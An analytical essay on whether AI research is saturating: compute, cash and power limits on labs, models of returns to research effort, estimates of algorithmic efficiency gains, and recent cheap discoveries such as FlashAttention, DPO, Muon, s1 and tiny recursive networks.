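A lab can take only a little of its rivals' computing at a time, because much of the supply is committed under long contracts and buying out other users is expensive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, so it added at most 30 percent to the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Rental prices for GPUs rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

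The room for expansion also shrinks as leading labs grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the next few years of AI, projects that the largest two or three developers will reach a 15 to 20 percent share of the world's AI computing. A lab with 20 percent could grow only fivefold by taking everything else. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent and quadrupled their computing each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have over 80 percent after five years and could then grow little faster than the chip industry.

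A government might try to get around these limits with a national project. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, the original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US output at its peak. The same share today would be about $130 billion a year. If all of it went to OpenAI, the company's planned computing budget for 2026 would be three to four times larger, which is less than a year of growth at the recent rate. Private spending already exceeds the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI-related investment reached about 0.8 percent of US output in early 2026.

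### Limits on cash, construction and power

A lab could also try to outspend its rivals by having new data centers built. Hyperscalers pay for most of that construction, and they are running short of cash. Free cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of results for the third quarter of 2026, reports negative free cash flow for three of the four largest hyperscalers: -$33.5 billion for Amazon, -$9.1 billion for Alphabet and -$2.1 billion for Meta. Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. The combined total was about -$26 billion, though the companies define the measure differently and Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine. The rating agency S&P expects a group of six such companies to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

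Companies can borrow to cover a shortfall, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes some of them turning more heavily to capital markets. An analyst quoted in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) expects the four to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. That total looks low, because the companies' plans for 2026 and the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely for 2027 already add up to nearly that much. The gap could be much larger unless cash flow also grows faster than the analyst expects.

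The size of the world economy sets a more distant limit. AI capex is already close to 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI estimates that chips usually provide about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Once the leading labs can no longer take a larger share of AI spending, quadrupling new computing every year would require total spending to triple every year, because 4 ÷ 1.3 is about 3. From 1 percent of world output, spending would reach 9 percent after two years and 27 percent after three. Investors would pay for that only if AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

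Forecasters noticed early that cost would limit the growth of computing. In 2018 OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about elevenfold a year. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* calculated that this pace would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years. The computing used in the largest language model training runs has since grown four- to fivefold a year, less than half the earlier rate.

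Money also can't buy finished data centers immediately. Microsoft planned to invest about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but invested only $45 billion because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late, according to 王. Memory chips are scarce, and electricity is another constraint. OpenAI's data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a seven- to tenfold expansion with the same chips would require 13 to 19 gigawatts, roughly the output of 13 to 19 nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but a lab would have to wait for them.

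Christiano expected skilled people to be the limit, but labs are also short of computing power. This makes fairly little difference to whether one lab can jump ahead by outspending the rest. When any important input is scarce, a lab that doubles its budget gets less than twice as much research, because part of the money goes to higher prices or pay.

### Where a hundredfold increase is still possible

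These limits apply to frontier AI as a whole, but smaller fields such as weather forecasting still have room for a sudden rise in spending. The most powerful commercial supercomputer that Thompson and colleagues mention had 3,200 GPUs, and the main American weather agency's computer was weaker. Increasing the agency's computing power a hundredfold would take fewer than 320,000 GPUs of that older kind, which is well within the capacity of Colossus 1.

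The same work found that each tenfold increase in computing reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. If that relation held, a hundredfold increase would reduce it by two-thirds of a degree. The error fell by 2.8 degrees between 1972 and 2017, so this would be more than ten years of progress at the average rate, made all at once. The jump would still be fairly unimportant, because forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the United States, roughly a tenth of a percent of its output, and the better ones would add only a fraction of that.

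Robotics would matter much more. Shulman pointed out that manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and that the quality of robot software limits how far Amazon can automate its warehouses. But investors can see this too, so robotics is less likely than weather forecasting to stay cheap enough for one company to multiply spending on it a hundredfold.

The most important exception may be inside the frontier labs. One percent of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 is $500 million. The company could spend that much on a research method that has so far received $5 million, a hundredfold increase, without much effect on its other work. AI chips can run many kinds of experiment, so the lab would not need to build anything first. Yudkowsky worries that somebody will put a billion dollars into an odd approach before anyone else has put in a hundred million, so his worry is still realistic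 even in a field that spends a trillion.

OpenAI jumped ahead by outspending its rivals on GPT-3, which cost at least a hundred times as much to train as GPT-2, according to Strubell's and Li's estimates. Its rivals were skeptical and took a year or two to respond. They now have computing power on a similar scale to OpenAI's and much more reason to copy a success quickly, so a lab that tried this today would probably have a shorter lead, unless it could keep its method secret.

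## Does each unit of research effort now yield less?

Each doubling of the efficiency of AI methods probably takes more research effort than the one before. The same is true in industries from farming to computer chips, and chips kept improving quickly for decades, so this pattern alone is not evidence of saturation. Saturation would mean that progress now takes more effort than the earlier pattern implied. Published estimates don't show that, but they are too rough to rule it out, and some of the progress they measure may come from larger training runs rather than new ideas.

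### The standard model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. One common way to write it is

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the efficiency of AI methods. It doubles when researchers can get the same result with half the computing.
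- E is the research effort made each year.
- θ is a constant that depends on the units.
- λ, usually between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth. If λ is 0.5, it produces only 41 percent more, because some teams repeat what others are doing.
- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.3, each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given effort produces by 19 percent.

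The equation for software in Epoch AI's GATE model has the same form, with φ in place of β. Growth rates here use natural logarithms, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

Suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so E^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. This means that

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

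and dividing both sides by β and by the growth rate of E gives the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

When yearly effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year. If effort grows by 40 percent a year, r is 1.10 ÷ 0.34, or about 3.3, and each further doubling of efficiency takes about 25 percent more effort than the last. If effort doubles every year, r is about 1.6 and each doubling takes about 50 percent more effort than the last. If effort quadruples every year, r is about 0.8 and each doubling takes 2.4 times as much effort as the last. So each unit of effort yields less at any value of r, at least when progress is measured in doublings. A fall in r would indicate saturation in a stronger sense.

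Chip research fits this pattern. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, while Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort rose 18-fold. An effective researcher in 2014 therefore contributed only an eighteenth as much to that growth as one in the early 1970s. But transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period while effort doubled only about four times, which implies an r of roughly 5. Chip research was already getting much harder by 1990, yet transistor counts kept doubling at about the same pace until 2014.

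### What a surge in effort should do

On a steady path, where research effort grows at a constant rate, researchers can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. To estimate λ separately, they need a period in which that growth rate changed, and the boom after 2022 may be one.

If λ is 0.5, a tenfold rise in effort multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Tripling a growth rate is a very large change. A field whose efficiency had tripled every year would briefly improve at a rate of 32-fold a year. The boost then fades because better methods leave harder problems behind. Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for this adjustment, which in the notation used here is

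yearly change in the logarithm of A's growth rate = λ × growth rate of E − β × growth rate of A

The example below applies it to a field in which effort had been doubling and efficiency tripling every year, with λ fixed at 0.5 and r at 1.6. The example compares a sudden tenfold jump in effort, after which effort keeps doubling every year, with a lasting change from doubling effort every year to quadrupling it.

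| Time since the change | Efficiency growth after a sudden tenfold jump | Efficiency growth when effort starts to quadruple yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| One year | 8.4-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Two years | 5.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Three years | 4.3-fold | 7.0-fold |
| Long run | 3-fold | 9-fold |

A gradual rise is closer to what happened after 2022, since budgets and staff grew over several years. In that case, efficiency growth speeds up only modestly at first. After a little over three years, effort is ten times what it would have been on the old trend, but the growth rate of efficiency has not quite doubled.

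The example also shows how a surge in effort can look like saturation. When effort starts to quadruple, its growth rate doubles at once, but efficiency takes time to respond. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's therefore gives an r that drops immediately from 1.6 to 0.8, then recovers to 1.4 after three years. The rule for how hard ideas are to find stays the same throughout, so the apparent fall in returns comes only from measuring them before growth has settled back to a steady path.

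These estimates depend on λ, and 0.5 is only a convenient assumption. With GATE's default for hardware research, 0.14, a tenfold rise in effort would speed up progress by just 38 percent. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of automated researchers, people's ability to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results may limit progress. That would be a reason to expect a low λ when effort rises quickly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could measure the effect directly by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing, though this would be expensive.

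### How fast have methods improved?

The usual historical benchmark comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They collected results from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a statistical model in which performance depends on a system's size, training data and date. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. Halving every 8.4 months is an improvement of about 2.7-fold a year, which most later writers round to three.

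Ho has since criticized the estimate, pointing out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the statistical model treats all labs as equally good at any given date, which is plainly false. Researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for yearly improvement widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

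More recent estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the training data and the size of the model fixed, which leaves out gains from better data.
- Ho's own best guess covers all stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, looks at how cheaply later developers reach a level that someone else has already reached.
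- *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and three colleagues, starts from the price of running models.

| Estimate | Period or date | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | | 1.6-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, adjusted for hardware | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Ho, all training | February 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
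| MIRI, catching up | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The large figures for catching up partly reflect distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of a model called BERT and took 3 percent of the computing to train. Counting only the small model's training gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, but nobody could have made DistilBERT without first training BERT. Distillation reduces the computing needed to copy existing abilities much more than the computing needed to reach new ones.

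*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources estimate that efficiency doubles every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues measured training efficiency, "The Price of Progress" measured the cost of running models, and the third figure is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### Why a falling price is not a pure measure of methods

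In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost on a single test can fall much faster than this average. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

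Better methods explain only part of the 13-fold fall. Dividing 13 by 1.3, the usual yearly improvement in computing per dollar, leaves a factor of 10. Jason Li's figures imply that the newest chips' extra advantage in running models contributed a further factor of about 1.8 in one year, which would bring the remainder below six. That remainder includes the effects of distillation and cuts in profit margins. It also reflects the cost of using a model, while the standard estimates of algorithmic progress measure the cost of training one.

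"The Price of Progress" tries to remove the other causes of falling prices. Gundlach and his colleagues used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep sellers from charging much more than their costs. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, the remaining improvement was about 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions. The paper cites earlier work in which unadjusted prices fell by anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, so the excluded causes can have a very large effect.

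### Did progress speed up after 2022?

Ho's old estimate was 3-fold a year and his new guess is 10-fold, which suggests that progress sped up. The logarithmic growth rate would have roughly doubled, from 1.1 to 2.3, about what the model predicts when effort goes from doubling to quadrupling every year. But much of the difference may come from counting more kinds of progress. The old figure leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including the methods that made reasoning models possible. Ho himself says only that progress may have sped up in recent years.

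"The Price of Progress" suggests the opposite. If effort had begun quadrupling each year at the end of 2022, efficiency should have grown about five- to sevenfold a year during the period the study covers. The paper estimates only 3.2-fold, though its 90 percent interval reaches 6.8. Unadjusted prices don't show much acceleration either. An informal analysis cited in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that the cost of running language models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or 10-fold a year, which is not far below Epoch AI's 13-fold.

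Growth in research effort may have changed less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI spent about $8 million on cloud computing in 2017 and about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, an average increase of 2.5-fold a year. From 2024 to 2025, its research compute spending grew only 1.6-fold. These figures are in dollars and cover only one company, and the 2017 figure may include computing unrelated to research. But if effort at the leading labs was already more than doubling every year before ChatGPT, the model predicts a steady pace of progress afterward.

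No evidence shows the growth rate tripling. The only estimates that high come from catching up, where distillation inflates them. A smaller speed-up is plausible, and the failure to find a clear one has at least three possible explanations: λ is low, ideas have become harder to find, or effort did not depart far from its earlier trend. Only the second would count as saturation. If the easy gains had nearly run out, efficiency growth should have slowed despite the extra money, but apart from Gundlach's narrower measure, no recent central estimate is below the historical 3-fold.

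### Published estimates of r

The most widely discussed estimate comes from "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?", by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper examines whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest model, they can if r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. Each doubling of effort then more than doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. That threshold has no special importance for saturation, since a field can have plenty of easy gains left with r below 1.

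Eth and Davidson relied most on Epoch AI's work on image recognition, which compared growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the computing needed for a fixed level of accuracy. That amount of computing halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency had improved by a median of 28 percent a year while employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7 percent, which gives an r of about 4.

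In 2025, Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill estimated returns for language models directly, but warned that the whole debate relies on weaker data than most people realize. Tadepalli collects their figures alongside his own.

| What the estimate covers | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
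| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Learning to play Atari games from less data | 1.6 | | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI, cited by Tadepalli |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought |
| AI software as a whole | | 1–4 | Forethought |
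| AI software with a fixed stock of chips | | 0.5–2 | Forethought |
| AI software, recent years | 1.1 | 0.45–2.5 | Tadepalli |
| AI software, recent years | about 1 | | Cunningham and colleagues |

Forethought's range for r across all AI software is based partly on judgment. Eth and Davidson thought the narrower estimates missed improvements in fine-tuning and new capabilities, each of which might as much as double r. They then lowered the range for a world with a fixed number of chips, because researchers' computing power for experiments would no longer grow each year.

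Tadepalli estimated r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. He combined four sources, including "The Price of Progress" and the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, to estimate that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (a log growth rate of 0.92). He measured effort by staff numbers at frontier labs, mostly OpenAI's, which had grown about 2.4-fold a year. He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the plausible range of each input, and r was above 1 in 56 percent of the draws.

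Tadepalli acknowledges that this calculation combines figures from different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates mostly cover the decade before. If research effort grew more slowly in that decade, dividing the decade's progress by the later growth in staff makes returns look too low. Counting all staff also biases the result downward, since sales and support departments have probably grown faster than research.

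Cunningham and colleagues count computing as well as people as research effort. They calculate the growth rate of effort by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose a lab spends a third of its research budget on people and two-thirds on computing, and that the number of researchers doubles each year while computing quadruples. The growth rate of effort is then ⅓ × 0.69 + ⅔ × 1.39 = 1.16, or about 3.2-fold a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues had no reliable spending shares, but they estimated that staff and experimental computing each grew about threefold a year. The computing that labs use to run AI models for research has recently grown much faster, but they thought it was probably still a small share of spending, so they assumed that total effort tripled. With efficiency also tripling, they got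 an r of 1.

The recent estimates near 1 are lower than the estimate of 1.9 for language models, but they don't show that returns have fallen, because the estimates use different measures of effort and mix different periods. The uncertainty about efficiency alone could hide a large change. r is 0.3 if efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year and effort quadruples, but 3.3 if efficiency grows 10-fold and effort doubles. Each of these growth rates has some support.

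### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether these measures capture research at all. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements to try to find out which were responsible.

They trained small transformers, removed later refinements one at a time, such as better ways to tell a model the order of the words, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same performance. Most refinements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the refinements and the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so many improvements evidently fix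 some of the same problems. Most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained.

The missing part seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how quickly each improved with more computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend gives a gap of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and a wider gap at larger budgets.

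They found one other change whose benefit grows with scale, a correction to how developers divide computing between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase the amount of training data just as fast as model size.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
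|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

These results don't fit well with Christiano's guess that an LSTM with routine fixes would trail the transformer by a factor of about three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gundlach and colleagues used a standard LSTM without later fixes, but those fixes would have to be very effective to close a gap of 77-fold, let alone 352-fold. Still, the gain arrived gradually, because the transformer was only moderately better at small scale and its advantage grew as companies bought more computing. A single large idea can therefore produce years of smooth progress, so a smooth record is poor evidence that progress came from many small ideas.

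Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who discovers nothing new but trains a larger transformer every year, using a refinement that always halves the computing required. The developer's methods appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a plain transformer, because the gain over a plain transformer is always twofold.

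Estimates of r then credit research with progress that came from buying chips. For example, suppose that measured efficiency triples every year, and that using the same methods at larger scale would alone raise it by 63 percent a year. The remaining gain is a factor of 3 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.84, a year. If research effort doubles every year, removing the effect of scale lowers r from 1.6 to 0.9. The true correction could be smaller or larger, since the 63 percent depends on an uncertain extrapolation.

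The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and Ho notes that the experiments were around five orders of magnitude smaller than the largest training runs they were applied to. A small error in the measured trend becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. People have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between them. The 3,360-fold total also falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Some of that difference may come from data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

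Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent gains. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and examples written by other models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each have billions of dollars in data-related costs. If better data is the main source of progress, counts of researchers leave out a large and fast-growing part of the effort, and returns to research are lower than those counts suggest.

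### What r leaves out

Nobody has published a convincing test of saturation, which would estimate r before and after 2022 using the same measures of efficiency and effort. The existing figures are compatible both with unchanged returns and with returns that have fallen by half. They do make it unlikely that further research now achieves almost nothing, because methods still seem to improve several-fold a year by most measures.

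These estimates are much less informative about approaches that have received little money. An estimate for language models averages over the research people did, most of which concerned transformers. Returns could be falling for transformers but still be high for some neglected alternative, and the average would hardly change. Estimates for smaller fields don't help much, because they cover different problems rather than different routes to general AI. They range from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for logic problems, with no sign that less-funded fields consistently have higher returns.

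The average also doesn't show how unevenly gains arrive. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes produced 88 percent of the progress they could explain. A researcher who had estimated r in early 2017 from small refinements to the LSTM would have missed the transformer. Christiano's argument depends on large gains of this kind becoming rare as spending grows, and r does not measure how rare they are.

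Growth in computing may itself keep creating easy gains. Forethought suggests that when there are enough chips to train at a new scale, researchers can quickly find methods that work at that scale and that nobody had reason to look for earlier. Some of these methods might look useless in small experiments. If so, research could stay productive while computing grows quickly and slow when that growth slows, even if researchers still had many good ideas that they no longer had the computing power to test.

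## Are researchers still finding cheap ideas with large effects?

Small teams have kept finding cheap and useful ideas since 2022. But most of the recent ones either give only a small gain in large models or depend on an expensive model that somebody else had already trained. Four questions help in judging any such idea:

- What did the discovery cost?
- How large was the gain?
- How long had the idea been feasible before somebody found it?
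- Did the gain survive in large models?

The delay between when an idea could first be tested and when someone found it shows how thoroughly the field had searched. Researchers missed an idea if anyone could have tested it five years earlier, but finding one within a few months of its becoming testable suggests that they search well.

Most of the dollar figures here cover only computing, at $2 an hour for an H100. Where only the number of arithmetic operations is known, the cost is calculated for a chip running at a quarter of its peak speed, so $2 buys about 9 × 10^17 operations. Salaries usually cost more than the computing.

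### Two discoveries from 2022

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples before each question they gave to PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's score on a test of grade-school math rose from 18 to 57 percent. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it writes. Writing out the steps therefore lets it do more computation before it answers, and each step is easier than the whole problem.

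Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its steps before answering, could be tested on a finished model without further training. The test had been feasible since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, and that summer players of a text game built on GPT-3 noticed that the model did arithmetic better when it explained its steps. Researchers took another year and a half to test this properly. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so a trial on a small model would have suggested that it was useless. It has since become more important, because today's reasoning models work by writing long chains of steps.

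FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in May 2022, makes transformers faster without changing what they compute. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, compares every word of a text with every other, so a text of 4,000 words produces a table of 16 million comparisons. Earlier programs wrote this table to the GPU's main memory and read it back, which left the chip idle much of the time while data moved. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit into the small, fast memory on the chip and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a widely used program.

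In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that the FlashAttention experiments took 6.2 × 10^20 operations, which would cost about $1,400 today. The transformer was five years old when FlashAttention was published. Five months earlier, a Google team had published a related way of saving memory, after experiments that would now cost less than $5. FlashAttention gives the same output as standard attention at any scale, so using it doesn't risk making a model worse. Meta adopted it for its Llama 3 models.

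These are two clear cases of cheap ideas with large and lasting effects, but both came before ChatGPT, so they show what researchers had missed when the field had less money. Ideas found since then are a better test of whether the extra money has used up the easy gains.

### A shortcut for learning from preferences

Developers improve chatbots by training them on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the older method, which Christiano helped invent in 2017, developers first train a second model to score answers the way people would. They then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

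In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that developers could do without both the second model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result about the best possible chatbot under such a penalty, which gives each answer y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(score(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here p₀(y) is the answer's probability before this training, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities for a question add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

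score(y) = β × log(p(y) ÷ p₀(y)) + β × log(Z)

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when two answers are compared. The chatbot's own probabilities therefore already imply a score for each answer. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers adjust those probabilities directly until the answers people preferred score higher.

The experiments behind direct preference optimization (DPO) were probably cheap, since the largest model had about 6 billion parameters. In a summarization test, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to reference summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the older reinforcement learning method. DPO's main benefit was simpler training rather than much better results. It had been feasible for about four years when it was published in 2023, since researchers had first applied the older method to language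 models in 2019. Meta later used DPO on a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. But Shusheng Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that the older method did better when carefully tuned, and developers of reasoning models have relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

### Muon and the shrinking speedup

The Muon optimizer came out of a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Participants use eight H100s to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as fast as they can. In 2024, the starting program took 45 minutes and cost $12 in computing. In 2025, the record fell below three minutes, which costs about 80 cents. Ideas are cheap to test this way, since a thousand half-hour trials would cost $8,000.

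An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training examples. AdamW, the standard one, adjusts the size of the change for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in late 2024, treats a whole matrix of parameters together. The raw change to a matrix is often much stronger in some directions than in others, so the model learns little from the weak ones. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal by repeating this step five times, starting from a scaled-down version X of the raw change:

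X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The constants a, b and c push every strength toward 1 without changing the directions. GPUs multiply matrices quickly, so the step adds little time. Muon sped up the contest task by a factor of about 1.35.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains like this persist in larger models. It compared 11 optimizers on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each optimizer's settings separately. It defined speedup as the amount of training data AdamW needs to reach a given performance, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

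Several earlier papers had claimed twofold speedups over AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only AdamW's learning rate could double the speed of a commonly used training recipe, so many of those claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. No optimizer they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best speedups fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved average scores on practical tests. Wen and colleagues extended the trend and predicted that the optimizer Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

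That prediction goes well beyond the sizes they tested, and it assumes a modest amount of training data per parameter. Developers now often use much more, and at any given size, the speedups grew with more data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. This shows that the variant works at scale, but not how much computing it saved. Matrix-based optimizers go back at least to 2018, so the field took about six years to find a version that became popular, and the gain seems to have been modest.

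### Reasoning for $14

In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model with only 1,000 training examples. The experiment, called s1, used a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The examples were hard questions with worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and cost about $14 in computing.

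The team also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, the program added the word "Wait", and the model often then checked its work and corrected a mistake. On a mathematics competition, the original model scored 27 percent, the retrained model scored 50 percent, and the retrained model with the added "Wait" scored 57 percent. The competition has only 30 questions, so the last improvement was two more correct answers.

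Most of the money was spent before the s1 training run. Alibaba had trained its Qwen models on up to 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For a model of this size, that takes about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or nearly $8 million of computing, more than 500,000 times what the s1 training run cost. Google had also paid for the model that wrote the solutions. Spending more on examples still helped. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples and reached 73 percent.

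The s1 experiment had been feasible for only a few months. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Google's followed in December. A university team soon found an inexpensive way to copy much of the models' new ability, as one would expect in a field where many people look for cheap gains.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for AI for a long time. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Large models usually got the best results until *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) described a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45 percent on the first version and 8 percent on the harder second version. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 16 percent and 1 percent.

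The network, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), repeatedly improves one draft answer. It stores the question, the current draft and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each round, it goes through three cycles of updating the notes six times and then revising the draft. It runs for up to 16 rounds. Training compares the draft with the correct answer after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. Reusing the same two layers gives it the depth of a much larger network with fewer parameters, which makes it less likely to overfit the small set of examples.

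The ARC training run took about three days on four H100s and cost roughly $600. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, a version of TRM scored 87 percent after training on only 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies of them, while R1 scored zero. Making the network bigger is the usual approach, but doubling the number of layers reduced the Sudoku score to about 80 percent.

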